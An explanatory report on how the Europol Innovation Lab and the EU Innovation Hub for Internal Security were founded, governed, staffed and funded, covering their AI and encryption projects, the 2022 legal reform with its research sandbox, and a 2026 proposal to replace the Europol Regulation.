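# The founding and mandate of the Europol Innovation Lab and the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security

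## Why did EU ministers want an innovation lab at Europol, and what did they agree in 2019?

The Europol Innovation Lab is a team inside Europol, the EU Agency for Law Enforcement Cooperation in The Hague. It follows new technology for police forces and helps them build tools together. The EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security is a separate network of EU agencies and European Commission services, hosted by Europol. It also covers border management, criminal justice and the security side of migration and customs. Both originated in a discussion among ministers in Luxembourg on 8 October 2019.

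### The institutions

Europol describes its job as supporting national police forces against terrorism, serious crime that affects two or more member states, and crime that harms a common interest under EU policy. Much of this work involves handling information. In 2019, staff at its Operational Centre wrote more than 9,300 operational reports, according to Europol's *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2019* (2020). The agency's powers come from an EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/794* (2016), which the European Parliament and the Council enacted together.

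Justice and interior ministers of the member states meet in the Justice and Home Affairs (JHA) Council, one of the formations of the Council of the EU. The member state holding the Presidency chairs the meetings and writes most of the papers for debate. The Presidency rotates every six months, and Finland held it in the second half of 2019. The Standing Committee on Operational Cooperation on Internal Security (COSI), made up of senior national officials, sits below the ministers. It steers practical cooperation between police, customs, border guards and judicial authorities, and often discusses a subject before ministers take it up.

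The EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, then Gilles de Kerchove, advises the Council. The Coordinator can make proposals to ministers and agencies but cannot give them orders.

### How the idea reached ministers

Innovation was already on Europol's own agenda. The fourth of five priorities in its Strategy 2020+, which it adopted in December 2018, is to "be at the forefront of innovation and research for law enforcement". In its report for 2019, however, Europol reported only progress in defining the scope and activities of its innovation work.

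The push for a new body came from the EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator. In early April 2019 he held a two-day seminar at an innovation campus in France, where some 40 senior officials met about 15 experts on disruptive technologies. The officials came from the Commission, the Parliament, the Council's secretariat, the main agencies and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU bodies handle personal data. The Coordinator set out his lessons from the seminar in a paper of 8 May, Council document 9069/19. A public version, *Disruptive technologies and internal security and justice* (2019), followed on 3 June.

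He argued that security services were making too little use of technology that could help them detect attacks, analyse large amounts of data or trace terrorist money. The innovation was happening mostly in large non-European companies and open communities of developers, and criminals could use the results, as they had with cryptocurrencies. Public funding was not closing the gap, as the security strand of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, accounted for just under 2.5 per cent of the total.

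His remedy was a "joint innovation lab" for the EU's justice and home affairs agencies (the JHA agencies), under Europol's leadership and with the support of others such as Frontex, the border agency, and Eurojust, which links prosecutors. He gave it five tasks:

- to assess the risks and opportunities of new technologies continuously, with long-term forecasting;
- to create a shared "data lake", a common store of reliable data on which the agencies could train AI tools;
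- to secure lawful access to data, with the help of the Commission and the EDPS, and to settle conflicts between security, privacy and transparency in operational cases;
- to plan how the agencies would attract and train technical staff;
- to start pilot projects in the manner of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which means releasing money quickly, accepting failure and deciding early whether to go on.

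The proposal went well beyond monitoring new technology. Its data lake would have done more than connect the agencies' existing databases, and the Coordinator acknowledged the legal difficulties. He called data protection rules indispensable, but wrote that they "should not become obstacles in principle" and that the agencies' mandates might need modernising.

A narrower version appeared over the summer. On 17 July Julian King, the commissioner for the Security Union, led a meeting on emerging technology and law enforcement. Participants supported a joint venture between Europol and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, "to start the work immediately". This account comes from a footnote in a 2020 note by the EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator, *Embracing new and disruptive technologies in internal security and justice*. The Coordinator thought a tool for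 law enforcement would be a "building block" for the broader body he wanted. Before any minister had spoken in favour of a lab, there were already two conceptions of it, one serving the police and the other serving all the justice and home affairs (JHA) agencies.

Ministers were also attracted by the chance to pool resources. Before an informal COSI meeting in The Hague on 8 and 9 July, the Finnish Presidency wrote a paper on Europol's future. Its list of seven challenges, reproduced in Statewatch's *Council of the EU*, has technological developments first and the pooling of resources fifth. Pooling would have appealed to smaller member states, since few of them could afford to develop AI tools or decryption methods alone.

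### What the Presidency asked

After COSI debated new technologies in September 2019, the Presidency wrote a paper for ministers, *The future direction of EU internal security* (Council of the EU, document 12496/19, 30 September 2019). The Presidency reported that member states in COSI supported "an overarching structure at Europol" to analyse developments, work on innovation and research, and talk to industry and academia. This structure "could take the form of an Innovation Lab". Member states had also asked for a better definition of the lab's tasks and priorities, and wanted to know who would pay for new assignments.

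The paper described technology as both a threat and an opportunity. The threats included the criminal use of drones, 3D printing and encryption, and fraud using biometric features. The opportunities included facial and number plate recognition and "predictive policing", the use of large data sets to forecast crime. The Presidency called the limitations of the existing legal framework "obvious", citing the rules on profiling and Europol's difficulties with personal data from private parties. But it also wanted a balance with fundamental rights.

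The paper closed by asking ministers whether they agreed on four points:

1. The EU needs a coordinated approach to new technologies, so that national authorities and EU agencies do not overlap.
2. The lab "to be created at Europol" should monitor and drive innovation, including by creating common technological solutions that pool scarce resources and save money.
3. The lab should bring law enforcement together with academia and existing public bodies.
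4. Governments should take the needs of law enforcement into account systematically across technologies, as with 5G and lawful interception (the legally authorised tapping of communications).

In its second point, the Presidency took it as given that there should be a lab and asked what the lab should do.

### What ministers said on 8 October

The Council of the EU's *Outcome of the Council Meeting* (2019), document 12837/19, gives the fullest public account of the debate, in half a page. Ministers discussed the challenges and opportunities that new technologies bring for internal security, including artificial intelligence, drones, 5G networks, encryption and anonymisation, biotechnologies, 3D printing and the internet of things. They then "expressed their overall support for the creation of an innovation lab at Europol".

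In this account, the lab had two functions. It "could act as an observatory of new technological developments", and it could promote innovation, partly by developing common solutions for member states' internal security work. Ministers wanted all relevant actors to cooperate, including other research bodies and EU agencies, without duplicating existing structures. They also saw a need for stronger cooperation with the private sector. Support was narrower on funding, with "a number of ministers" repeating that Europol needed appropriate funding in the talks on the EU's next long-term budget.

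This is modest compared with the Coordinator's paper. It keeps his first and last tasks in some form, as the observatory and the common solutions. It omits his data lake, his mechanism for settling legal conflicts and the DARPA method, as well as the Presidency's fourth point, on lawful interception. It also gives no budget, staff number or deadline. The Council of the EU's web summary, *Justice and Home Affairs Council, 7-8 October 2019* (2019), adds that ministers discussed "the possible tasks and priorities for this new lab", which suggests that they left these open.

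### Support, mandate or decision?

Officials soon began to describe the October debate in stronger terms than the record supports. A note in the record explains that where the Council has formally adopted a declaration, conclusions or a resolution, the heading indicates this and the text is in quotation marks. The item on new technologies has neither. The Council of the EU's *Draft Minutes* (2019) label item 11, on the sexual abuse of children, "Adoption" and confirm that the Council adopted conclusions. For item 13, "New technologies and Internal Security", they give only the label "Policy debate" and the number of the Presidency's paper, with no outcome or vote.

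Ministers had made a more formal request of Europol four months earlier, when the JHA Council adopted conclusions calling on the agency to develop a platform for sharing expertise on digital data (Wahl, 2019, *Council Calls for New Knowledge-Sharing Platform to Support Law Enforcement*). Such conclusions are not legally binding either, but they are an agreed text, whereas the lab had only a press summary.

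Within months, EU documents began to overstate what ministers had agreed in October 2019. In February 2020 the new Croatian Presidency quoted the record of the October meeting accurately in the Council of the EU's *EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security* (2020), but then called it "the Council mandate". In October 2020 the Council of the EU's *Report to the European Parliament and national Parliaments* (2020), an account of COSI's work, stated that ministers had granted "a broad mandate". In November Europol (2020) told COSI that it was implementing the "Council Decision of October 2019". In EU law a decision is a binding legal act, and the Council had not adopted one. Europol may have meant the word loosely, since three months later its *EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security* (2021) correctly cited the "Outcome" of the same meeting.

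Later accounts also changed what ministers were said to have supported. In 2019 they had backed an "innovation lab at Europol". The Coordinator wrote in February 2020 that they had endorsed his proposal for a body with many stakeholders, which he now called a Hub. A year later the Portuguese Presidency repeated the sentence from the 2019 record almost word for word in the Council of the EU's *The EU Innovation Hub* (2021), but wrote that ministers had supported "the creation of an Innovation Hub at Europol". According to a footnote, the new name is meant to distinguish the initiative from the agencies' own labs. The name is a reasonable choice, but using it to describe what ministers supported in 2019 is misleading, because a reader of the 2021 note would not learn that they had spoken of a lab, or that Europol was building one under the same authority.

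In its November 2020 update, Europol wrote that the Lab's functions would serve "the four objectives assigned to Europol by the JHA Council", but did not list them. Neither the record nor the draft minutes contain such a list for the Lab. The October record uses the words "four objectives" under the preceding item, on right-wing extremism. The most likely source is the Presidency's paper, which put four questions to ministers. If so, Europol treated those questions as instructions from ministers. Or Europol may have grouped the record's paragraphs into four, which the text would allow. In either case, the Council did not formally assign Europol four objectives at that meeting.

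### What such backing can do

The October debate still mattered. Ministers from across the EU favoured the lab and nobody visibly objected, which gave Europol good reason to start and officials good reason to keep working on the details. According to eucrim, a journal on EU criminal law, on 3 December 2019 ministers discussed the Finnish Presidency's final report, which included the lab. In January 2020 Europol's Executive Director moved three full-time posts to the project from elsewhere in the agency. She needed no new law for that, because an agency can organise its own staff within its existing tasks.

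The lab had political backing, but its three posts had to come out of Europol's constrained 2019 budget. That budget was well below Europol's first estimates, and the agency's Management Board, made up of representatives of the member states and the Commission, noted "with concern" in the annual report that important projects had been dropped as a result.

Ministers also could not widen Europol's powers by agreeing among themselves, because changing the regulation takes a proposal from the Commission and the consent of both the Parliament and the Council. On 2 December 2019, for example, the JHA Council adopted formal conclusions acknowledging an urgent operational need for Europol to request and receive data directly from private parties. The legal framework stayed as it was, and the Management Board could only welcome the Commission's plan to propose a new law. A lab would face the same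 kind of obstacle in training AI tools on police data. The Finnish Presidency had anticipated this and called for a review of Europol's mandate, as well as for the lab, in its November 2019 report, the Council of the EU's *Future direction of EU Internal Security* (2019). Parliament and Council amended the regulation in June 2022, in part to define Europol's role in research and innovation, and the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would replace it altogether.

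## Why is there a Hub as well as a Lab, and who runs it?

In 2019 ministers supported a single lab at Europol. By November 2020 Europol was reporting to COSI on two bodies and described the Hub as "a distinct entity from the Lab but hosted at the Lab".

The Lab and the Hub grew out of two separate ideas from 2019, one for a police lab and the other for a body for all the JHA agencies. Some of those agencies, such as Frontex, already had research units, and the name "Hub" distinguished the joint body from those units. In his February 2020 plan, the EU Counter-Terrorism Coordinator included the still-planned Europol Innovation Lab among the units whose expertise the Hub would use, and he asked for separate funding for the Hub and the Lab.

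On paper, national police forces take their needs and projects to the Lab. If a project also concerns borders, criminal justice, migration or customs, the Lab brings it to the Hub so that other agencies can join. For example, Europol started a project on accountability for AI in early 2021. Prosecutors and asylum officials, like police forces, have to answer for what they do with AI systems, so it made sense to run the project through the Hub. Eurojust, the fundamental rights agency FRA and the police training agency CEPOL took part in the first meeting.

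### Two designs from February 2020

Two papers on the Hub circulated in the days before COSI met on 21 February 2020, one by the Croatian Presidency (Council of the EU document 5757/20) and one by the Coordinator (document 6158/20). In both, Europol would host the Hub and the agencies would keep their existing structures. The papers differed mainly in how much the Hub could do by itself.

| | The Coordinator's plan (6158/20) | The design COSI confirmed (5757/20) |
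|---|---|---|
| Projects | Joint pilot projects in the manner of DARPA, from the start | Support for existing research first, pilot projects later |
| Money | A discretionary budget, plus EU research grants | No budget; a financial model to follow |
| Data | A shared data lake for analysis and for training AI | No provision |
| Conflicts between law and operations | A mechanism for working out solutions case by case | No mechanism, but FRA is a member and the EDPS a partner |
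| Foresight | One of five primary tasks | A later task, in close collaboration with the JRC |
| Governing body | Mainly EU agencies, with others joining for particular projects | Agencies, member states and the Commission |

The discretionary budget was central to the Coordinator's plan because he wanted projects that lasted weeks or months, and a body that had to apply for a grant each time could hardly run them. One of his examples was using blockchain, a shared tamper-resistant ledger, to exchange information in cross-border investigations.

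He was more careful about the data lake than he had been in 2019. The Hub would now study how to create one within existing law and with the support of the data protection authorities. One possible use was to test whether AI could detect when a person radicalises. For legal conflicts, he proposed that investigators and scientists work with the EDPS, FRA or the Commission's justice department to look for a lawful way to meet operational needs, such as police access to WHOIS, the register of internet domain name owners.

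The Presidency's design asked much less of everyone. The Hub would be a "collaborative network of innovation labs" that would not interfere with its members' autonomy. In 2020 and 2021 it would concentrate on four base tasks:

- mapping existing and future projects;
- assessing gaps and needs;
- supporting innovation and research on internal security;
- advising members on EU funding.

Foresight and the development of common technological solutions would come later, and the Presidency referred readers to the Coordinator's paper for these. They were the two functions ministers had named in October 2019, yet the Hub began without them, while the Lab took up both. This largely explains why there are two bodies. Europol could assign its own staff to the work at once, whereas a network of autonomous agencies first had to agree on what to do and who would pay.

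COSI confirmed the main principles on 21 February. According to the Council of the EU's *Standing Committee on Operational Cooperation on Internal Security* (2020), COSI also stressed that the operational and financial model needed more work and invited the agencies to propose pilot projects to show the value of working together.

### The principles of May 2020 and the call for AI and encryption

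On 15 May 2020, COSI adopted further principles on funding and staffing (document 7829/20). In the Hub's first phase, whichever innovation lab led a project would pay for it, and the project's partners could contribute. COSI invited the Commission to find ways to finance the later tasks. It also invited the Commission, Frontex, the IT agency eu-LISA and the EU drugs agency to lend Europol at least one person each for the Hub. Other agencies and member states could do the same.

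In July the Commission included the Hub in its new security strategy. The Science|Business news article *Commission to establish new R&D hub for internal security* (2020) described the Hub as a coordination mechanism between Europol, Frontex, eu-LISA and the JRC that also involved national laboratories and the private sector.

Ministers soon wanted the Hub to do more than coordinate. In a declaration and a Council resolution on Europol's future, which Europol cited in November 2020, they called on the Hub to begin work immediately and to prioritise technologies such as AI and encryption. In its conclusions of December 2020, the Council asked the Commission to remove legal barriers to pooling data between member states, especially for training and testing algorithms, and stressed the Hub's role in this. This put part of the Coordinator's data lake back on the agenda ten months after COSI had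 left it out, although the Hub still had no budget.

### How the Hub started work

Under the February 2020 design, a Steering Group would direct the Hub. A national representative nominated by COSI would chair the group jointly with DG HOME, the Commission's home affairs department. Europol would run the secretariat and head a Hub Team at its headquarters, made up of its own staff and staff from other agencies and member states.

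The agencies could not spare the staff, so they set up a "virtual Hub Team" instead, as Europol explained in a February 2021 report to COSI (Council of the EU document 5905/21). From November 2020, more than 30 people met online every fortnight. They came from nine JHA agencies, DG HOME, the JRC, the Council's secretariat and the Coordinator's office. Lab staff prepared the agenda, moderated the meetings and followed up on the results.

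In January 2021 the agencies agreed to pick "quick-win" projects. Ideally a project would involve at least two agencies, relate to AI or encryption, give first results within six months and finish within two years. It also had to fit within existing budgets, which in practice favoured work that an agency was already doing or had planned.

The candidate projects show this. The Commission was about to start work with Europol and the drugs agency on a tool for monitoring the darknet, the part of the internet where many illegal markets operate. Europol proposed accountability principles for AI. eu-LISA suggested using AI in ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system, to help compare travellers' data with risk indicators. Frontex put forward four projects, including a surveillance balloon for coastlines and a study of how the EU's environmental policy would affect border guards. The study had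 no obvious connection to AI or encryption. By mid-February, only the darknet tool and the accountability principles had started under the Hub.

The Steering Group was postponed. In Council of the EU document 5906/21, the Portuguese Presidency proposed that COSI return to the subject once the Hub's tasks were under way, so that it could learn from experience. Originally, the Steering Group was to direct the work from the beginning.

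### The Steering Group

The Presidency followed up in May 2021 with a detailed proposal, *The EU Innovation Hub for internal security* (Council of the EU, 2021). COSI would nominate the national co-chair and five other members for 18-month terms. The five would be one from each member state in the current "trio" of Presidencies and one each from the previous and next trios. The head of the Hub Team and a representative of the Council's secretariat would also have seats.

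An agency would get a seat only if it lent at least one member of staff to the Hub Team. This gave agencies a reason to contribute, but it could exclude those with few people to spare. The Presidency separately asked the Steering Group to consider ways to associate FRA with the work so that projects would take fundamental rights into account.

The Steering Group has considerable formal powers. It approves the Hub's priorities every four years and reviews them every two, approves projects, and checks that they have enough resources. COSI, which sits above it, gives strategic guidance. COSI endorsed the governance model in June 2021, about 16 months after it confirmed the Hub's main principles. In 2022 the co-chairs were Nicolas Bessot of DG HOME and Thierry Hartmann of the French interior ministry, according to the EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security's *Innovation Hub 2022* (2022).

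### AP4AI, a Hub project from start to finish

The accountability project became known as AP4AI (Accountability Principles for Artificial Intelligence). It began after the heads of the JHA agencies discussed AI in November 2020 and called on the agencies to consider accountability in their work. Europol led it with CENTRIC, a research body at Sheffield Hallam University in the UK. CEPOL, Eurojust, FRA, eu-LISA and the EU asylum agency contributed and helped validate the results.

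The project partners first drew up 12 principles against which an organisation can check its own procedures for developing and using AI, and tested them with practitioners from several disciplines. They then turned the principles into a tool. In 2023 they moved on to an online self-assessment version, and kept updating the content to match the expected requirements of the EU's AI Act. Self-assessment is cheap and easy to spread, but the result depends on how honestly an organisation answers, and the tool does not replace an outside check.

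By then AP4AI was moving away from the Hub. Europol (2023) told its Management Board that the project's focus seemed to be shifting to law enforcement. The Lab was improving the tool with its academic partner and planned to validate it further through a group of police AI experts. The other agencies could adopt it for their own sectors. In 2024 Europol was building on it to develop CC4AI, a web-based "compliance checker" with which internal security bodies can test existing or planned AI systems against the AI Act. Under the 2024 work plan in Council of the EU document 7745/24 ADD 1, the Hub's remaining role was to help validate, introduce and promote the checker.

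AP4AI is probably the best argument for the Hub, because several agencies with different duties agreed on one set of principles. A police team could hardly have achieved that alone. But Europol did much of the work, and the result went largely to the police.

### Who pays, and who does the work

The Hub Team estimated the cost of all this for the Steering Group in 2022. The figures appear in Council of the EU document 12658/22, a Presidency note from September of that year:

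| | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Projects | €4,150,000 |
| Staff, mainly at Europol and eu-LISA | €669,000 |
| Annual event | €96,000 |
| Total | €4,915,000 |

The Hub's projects, which included AP4AI, the darknet tool and a Frontex study of biometrics in travel, cost nearly five million euros. The participating agencies paid for them from their own budgets, and the Hub did not control the money. The Hub had no budget line, and the agencies could not draw on Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Every Hub project at the time was an initiative that an agency financed and then brought under the Hub's name.

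Staff were equally scarce. eu-LISA had lent one liaison officer, and France had sent an expert to the Lab who also supported some of the Hub's work. The Czech Presidency, which wrote the note, warned of a "capability-expectation gap": politicians kept asking the Hub to take on new projects without giving it the means. The Presidency feared that members would lose trust in the Hub if this continued.

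A year later little had changed. Europol still called the Hub "virtual" in September 2023, and eu-LISA was the only agency that had committed a full-time person to the Hub's secretariat. The Lab provided most of the resources, while the other members came to meetings and helped with selected activities to varying degrees. The Steering Group makes the decisions, but the Hub has depended on Europol for its day-to-day running.

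### From a mapping exercise to thematic clusters

The first of the four base tasks, mapping the organisations and topics in EU internal security research, took until 2022. The Hub did this at COSI's request and presented the findings to the Steering Group that September. That year's annual event also contributed to the mapping (Eurojust, 2022). The Hub Team then drew up a plan of activities for 2023 to 2026 (document 5603/23), which the Steering Group and COSI endorsed in early 2023. The plan covered AI, biometrics, encryption, secure communications, drones, virtual reality, the metaverse and technologies that protect privacy.

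This was a long list for a body with hardly any staff. After a Steering Group meeting in October 2023, the Hub Team narrowed it to four thematic clusters for 2024. One member leads each cluster, the others can join if they wish, and all remain free to run their own activities. The Coordinator had proposed a similar arrangement in 2020, with one organisation in charge of each activity.

The biometrics cluster shows why some problems need more than a police lab. Police forces, border guards and the EU's large databases use commercial systems to match faces and fingerprints, but few European authorities can test these systems independently. Most rely on evaluations by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and they cannot be sure that the algorithm the institute tested is the one they bought. The cluster, led by eu-LISA, set out to improve open-source tools that measure the quality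 of face images and fingerprints, and to study how a system's accuracy varies with age, gender and ethnicity.

The AI cluster, led by Europol, took up a new version of the shared data idea. The Commission was considering a "security data space" in which police and other authorities could develop and test digital tools. A feasibility study by the consultancy EY recommended a federated platform, which links separate data holders without moving all their data into one store. Some of the options gave the Hub a role in governing the platform. By March 2024 the Commission had not settled the design.

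The Hub's "first" report on encryption came out in June 2024, a few months later than planned. Europol, Eurojust, eu-LISA, DG HOME and the JRC wrote it together, and the 2024 work plan described it as the fourth edition of an existing joint series. It was meant to set out operational, technical and legal trends and to inform the High-Level Group on access to data, experts considering how police can lawfully obtain digital evidence. The group's 42 recommendations were before COSI in the same half-year, according to Council of the EU document 6543/25, so the report had little time to influence them.

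### The Hub in 2025 and 2026

All nine JHA agencies took part in the Hub in 2025. Its other members, as the European Commission (2025) lists them, are the European Public Prosecutor's Office, DG HOME, the JRC, the Council's secretariat and the Coordinator's office. A fifth cluster, on drones and defences against them, had joined the original four. The EU Justice and Home Affairs Agencies Network's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the leads and the main results:

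| Cluster | Lead | Work in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Europol | Exchanges on complying with the AI Act; talks on explainable AI |
| Biometrics | eu-LISA | Further work on the open-source tool for face images |
| Encryption | JRC | A decryption training platform, used to train experts from six member states |
| Drones | Frontex | Counter-drone trials in Portugal; a 60-day surveillance trial on the Bulgarian-Turkish border |
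| Foresight | DG HOME | Case studies on drug markets, new security threats and disaster resilience |

These results are more tangible than those the Hub had in 2021, though it is not always clear how much the Hub contributed. The JRC developed the decryption platform with CEPOL, and Europol supported the training, which is the kind of cooperation COSI intended. The drone trials look more like Frontex's own work, since the only reported involvement of the other agencies was an invitation to watch a demonstration. The Network's account of the Hub includes no staff or budget figures.

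The Hub has held an annual event since 2022. The first two, in Brussels, were well received but took a lot of the Hub Team's time. In November 2025 the Hub held the event jointly with CERIS, the Commission's network for security researchers and users, on the themes of the five clusters, according to the European Commission's *Joint CERIS and EU Innovation Hub for Internal Security Annual Event 2025* (2025). The Hub Team had also considered a retreat for senior officials, modelled on the Coordinator's 2019 seminar. The Council of the EU's *Standing Committee on operational cooperation on internal security* (2025) records that COSI asked in February 2025 for updates on a planned high-level seminar on innovation.

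At that meeting COSI also took note of the Hub's mid-term review of its priorities. A year later it took note of the work plan for 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Standing Committee on Operational Cooperation* (2026). The four-year plan expires at the end of 2026. In May the Council recorded that COSI had endorsed a Steering Group for July 2026 to December 2027. Under the 2021 rules, this group would be responsible for approving the next priorities.

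In September 2026 the Joint Research Centre (JRC) opened a Security Research and Innovation Campus to bring Europe's security community together "to test technologies and deploy them swiftly" (*JRC launches Security Research and Innovation Campus*, 2026). The campus was part of the EU's 2025 internal security strategy, and its field includes border management and law enforcement, according to *The science behind the new European Internal Security Strategy*, from the science news service AlphaGalileo. The campus overlaps with the Hub in subject and purpose, since COSI had wanted the Hub to serve as a testing ground and to get research into use. The JRC belongs to the Hub and leads its encryption cluster, so it is well placed to connect the two, but it is unclear whether they will have any formal arrangement.

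## How is the Lab organised, and what does the law let it do?

The Lab supplied most of the Hub's resources but was itself a small team. It started in January 2020 with three posts. That November, Europol told COSI that it would need 11 temporary agents, the main category of staff at EU agencies, to consolidate the Lab's work and launch the next phase of both bodies. Some of the 11 would have worked for the Hub.

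Europol reported to its Management Board that the Lab had 16 members by September 2023: 12 Europol staff, three experts on loan from France and the Netherlands at no cost to Europol, and a part-time contractor. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which evaluates parts of the 2022 reform, gives up to 11 full-time posts a year between 2022 and 2024, at a total cost of about €5.7 million. This number is probably lower because it leaves out the experts on loan.

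The Lab belongs to Europol's Information Management Unit and had three offices in 2023. The Projects office develops and distributes tools, and the Observatory follows emerging technology. Policy and Networks deals with member states, researchers and companies, and also looks after the Hub. Its work includes the Industry and Research Days, where companies and research bodies demonstrate their products. AI-based analytics, drones and deepfake detection were among the main subjects in February 2025, according to ENACT (2026), a Horizon Europe project.

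The Lab's own budget is less clear. For 2023, Europol gave a figure of €650,550 for the whole Information Management Unit, including travel. Europol's IT work plan was also supposed to reserve IT staff and money for the Lab, but these had "not materialised according to plan" because other work took priority.

### From a police need to a shared tool

A police force that needs a new tool can go to its national contact point in the European Clearing Board (EuCB). The contact points are innovation experts and investigators who meet the Lab regularly to pass on what their colleagues need. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, led the board's design in 2020 with the German Presidency and the Lab. The Dutch police chaired it in 2023, and the Lab acts as its secretariat.

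If several countries share a need, they can form a Core Group. One or more countries with a strong background in the technology lead the group and provide an expert, ideally on loan to the Lab. The members compare what they already have, choose the most suitable projects and develop them together. Europol takes part in every group and can lead one if necessary.

The first Core Group arose from police forces' need for secure video conferencing during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020 COSI asked the Lab to coordinate a study of existing systems and their gaps. Meanwhile, the BKA suggested a workshop on a common channel for video and messaging, and the Lab combined the two in one group.

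This arrangement lets a small team draw on expertise from across Europe, but a need can go unmet if no experienced police force volunteers to lead.

Europol wanted a budget line for Core Groups from the beginning. It introduced small grants in 2023 under a provision that lets it award money without a call for proposals. A group could apply for up to €60,000 if its project met the operational needs of at least two member states and others could share the results. The grant budget that year was €125,000, enough for two grants of the maximum size. That can pay for a prototype or a study, but hardly for a finished system that police forces across the EU can rely on.

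Police forces can download finished tools from the Europol Tool Repository. In September 2023 it had 24 tools, more than 1,500 users and more than 1,000 downloads. If those figures are close to the actual totals, many users had not downloaded anything. Europol reported that police in one member state used software from the repository to find a house linked to human trafficking, and that they arrested several suspects and freed several victims. It did not name the country or the software.

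Member states seem to like the service. When the Commission consulted them in 2025, one called the Lab's work "outstanding", and another said that countries with limited technical capacity get access to centrally developed tools. But these are individual comments in a short questionnaire, and the Commission had little evidence on results.

### The EU-funded AI projects

The Lab also coordinated Europol's part in four larger projects under Horizon 2020. Europol obtained grants for AIDA, GRACE and INFINITY in 2019 and for STARLIGHT in 2020. The first three projects were meant to produce AI and machine learning tools to help Europol support member states more efficiently. Because the projects overlapped in subject and ran for different lengths of time, later ones could improve on what earlier ones had developed.

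Europol's share of the grants was €3 million for 2020 to 2025, including about €2.5 million for staff. Europol acknowledged that the money and extra people were an important reason for taking part. But it could not hire technical staff quickly enough, and AIDA and INFINITY were understaffed. Europol paid back unused staff money for AIDA, apparently about €0.5 million, and expected to return a similar amount for INFINITY. If those figures are right, about two-fifths of the staff money for all four projects went unspent.

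The small team met its contractual obligations and delivered everything on time, but Europol acknowledged that the shortage had a "notable effect" on its own technical progress in the projects.

In 2023, Horizon 2020 funded five technical specialists at Europol, most of them working on the STARLIGHT project. They were due to leave when STARLIGHT ended in 2025. The Lab warned that Europol would lose critical expertise. Europol could no longer hire replacements in the same way because the law had changed.

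### What the 2022 reform allows

Regulation (EU) 2022/991, which amended the Europol Regulation of 2016, entered into force on 28 June 2022. Three articles matter most for the Lab:

- **Article 4a** requires Europol to monitor research and innovation relevant to its objectives. It also lets Europol support member states' research and run its own projects, including the training and testing of algorithms for specific police tools. Europol has to share the results with member states.
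- **Article 18** adds research and innovation to the purposes for which Europol may process personal data.
- **Article 33a** sets the safeguards for such projects.

The Lab had been missing the second of these powers. It could already bring police forces together and circulate software, but an AI tool for police work needs realistic data for training and testing. For example, a program that cleans up studio recordings may fail on a conversation recorded next to a busy road. The Commission also argued that unreliable or biased data would lead to poor technology.

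The reform also gave Europol a bigger role in Horizon Europe. Europol staff now advise the Commission on the design of certain calls for proposals and can help evaluate the bids. Once a project has started, they put its researchers in touch with police forces. In return, Europol lost the right to receive money directly from the programme, which left the Lab with less money for its own research. An agency that helps write the calls and judge the bids would have a conflict of interest if it also applied for the grants.

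### How the sandbox works

Article 33a in effect required Europol to build a Research and Innovation Sandbox, an isolated computing environment for working with personal data. Europol calls it ODIN, short for Operational Data for Innovation. In March 2023 the Management Board adopted a document listing the kinds of project that Europol intended to run there. As the European Commission describes the rules, a project then goes through these steps:

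1. Europol assesses the risks to the people whose data it wants to use, and consults its data protection officer and its fundamental rights officer.
2. The police force or other body that supplied the data gives its consent.
3. The Executive Director approves the project, and Europol informs the EDPS and the Management Board.
4. Europol makes a temporary copy of the data inside the sandbox. Only specifically authorised staff from Europol, national authorities and EU agencies may have access.
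5. The project team trains or tests its tool. It may not send the data elsewhere, and the processing may not lead to measures or decisions against the people concerned.
6. Europol deletes the copy when the project ends or the storage period runs out.

Article 33a requires Europol only to inform the EDPS about a project. A separate rule requires Europol to consult the EDPS before it starts a new type of processing that carries a high risk. That consultation can take up to two and a half months.

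The sandbox is now running. Europol completed it in 2023 at a cost of about €940,000, including staff, and expects to spend around €50,000 a year on upkeep. *Europol in Brief 2025* lists it as delivered and in use. But Europol had only recently finished the first tool when the Commission published its evaluation in December 2025.

That tool improves the sound of recordings. National police forces had asked the Lab for help with speech that was hard to hear over traffic and other noise. The Lab tested existing algorithms on real police recordings, and a person judged the results. Users may have to adjust settings such as filtering or compression for each recording. Europol planned to put the prototype in the Tool Repository if it succeeded.

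Three other projects were going through internal consultation in 2025. One would detect deepfakes of faces and another would identify synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The third would translate a rare language into European languages for police use.

Only one tool was finished in three years, and there is more than one explanation. The Commission wrote that the approval process ensures effective oversight but creates a significant administrative workload. Some member states complained that impact assessments discouraged investment in new digital tools. Europol estimated that responding to data protection supervision takes up 25 full-time posts across the agency, more than twice as many as the Lab has.

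Paperwork was not the only obstacle. Europol first had to build the sandbox, and its 2023 report shows that the Lab was short of IT support and had trouble recruiting specialists, neither of which a lighter procedure would have solved. The Commission concluded that it was too early to evaluate the research powers.

### What the Commission wants to change

On 24 June 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Europol Regulation. It argued that no member state can efficiently match criminals' use of AI and large-scale data on its own, and that separate national investments duplicate each other. The Commission therefore wants Europol to become a "technology and innovation hub" that develops tools for all member states.

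The Commission mentions neither the Lab nor the Hub in the explanatory memorandum, where it sets out its reasons and explains the articles. It describes a new Capabilities and Innovation Service inside Europol, and an advisory group of member states, EU bodies and experts. The service seems to be a larger successor to the Lab. The advisory group would do much of the same work as the EuCB and the Hub, and the Commission does not explain how they would fit together.

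The main changes for research and data would be as follows:

| | At present | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Countries volunteer for Core Groups, with Europol's support | A number of countries could also ask Europol to develop a common tool |
| EU funding | Europol advises on Horizon Europe but cannot receive its grants | Europol could take part in projects under the planned European Competitiveness Fund |
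| Research with personal data | Every project needs a data protection impact assessment | Only certain projects would need one |
| Urgent processing | Europol must ask the EDPS first, but can start before the opinion arrives | Europol could notify the EDPS, start, and consult it afterwards |
| People whose data Europol may process | Mainly suspects, victims, witnesses and other listed groups | Also people outside those groups, where necessary and proportionate |

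The proposal would keep the isolated environment, restricted access and prior authorisation for research projects, but these safeguards would not apply when Europol develops or deploys an existing tool and the "nature, scope, and purpose" of the processing stay the same. Europol could then make a routine software update without a full procedure. The effect of this exemption depends largely on who decides whether anything important has changed, since retraining an AI model on new data can alter its results even if its purpose stays the same.

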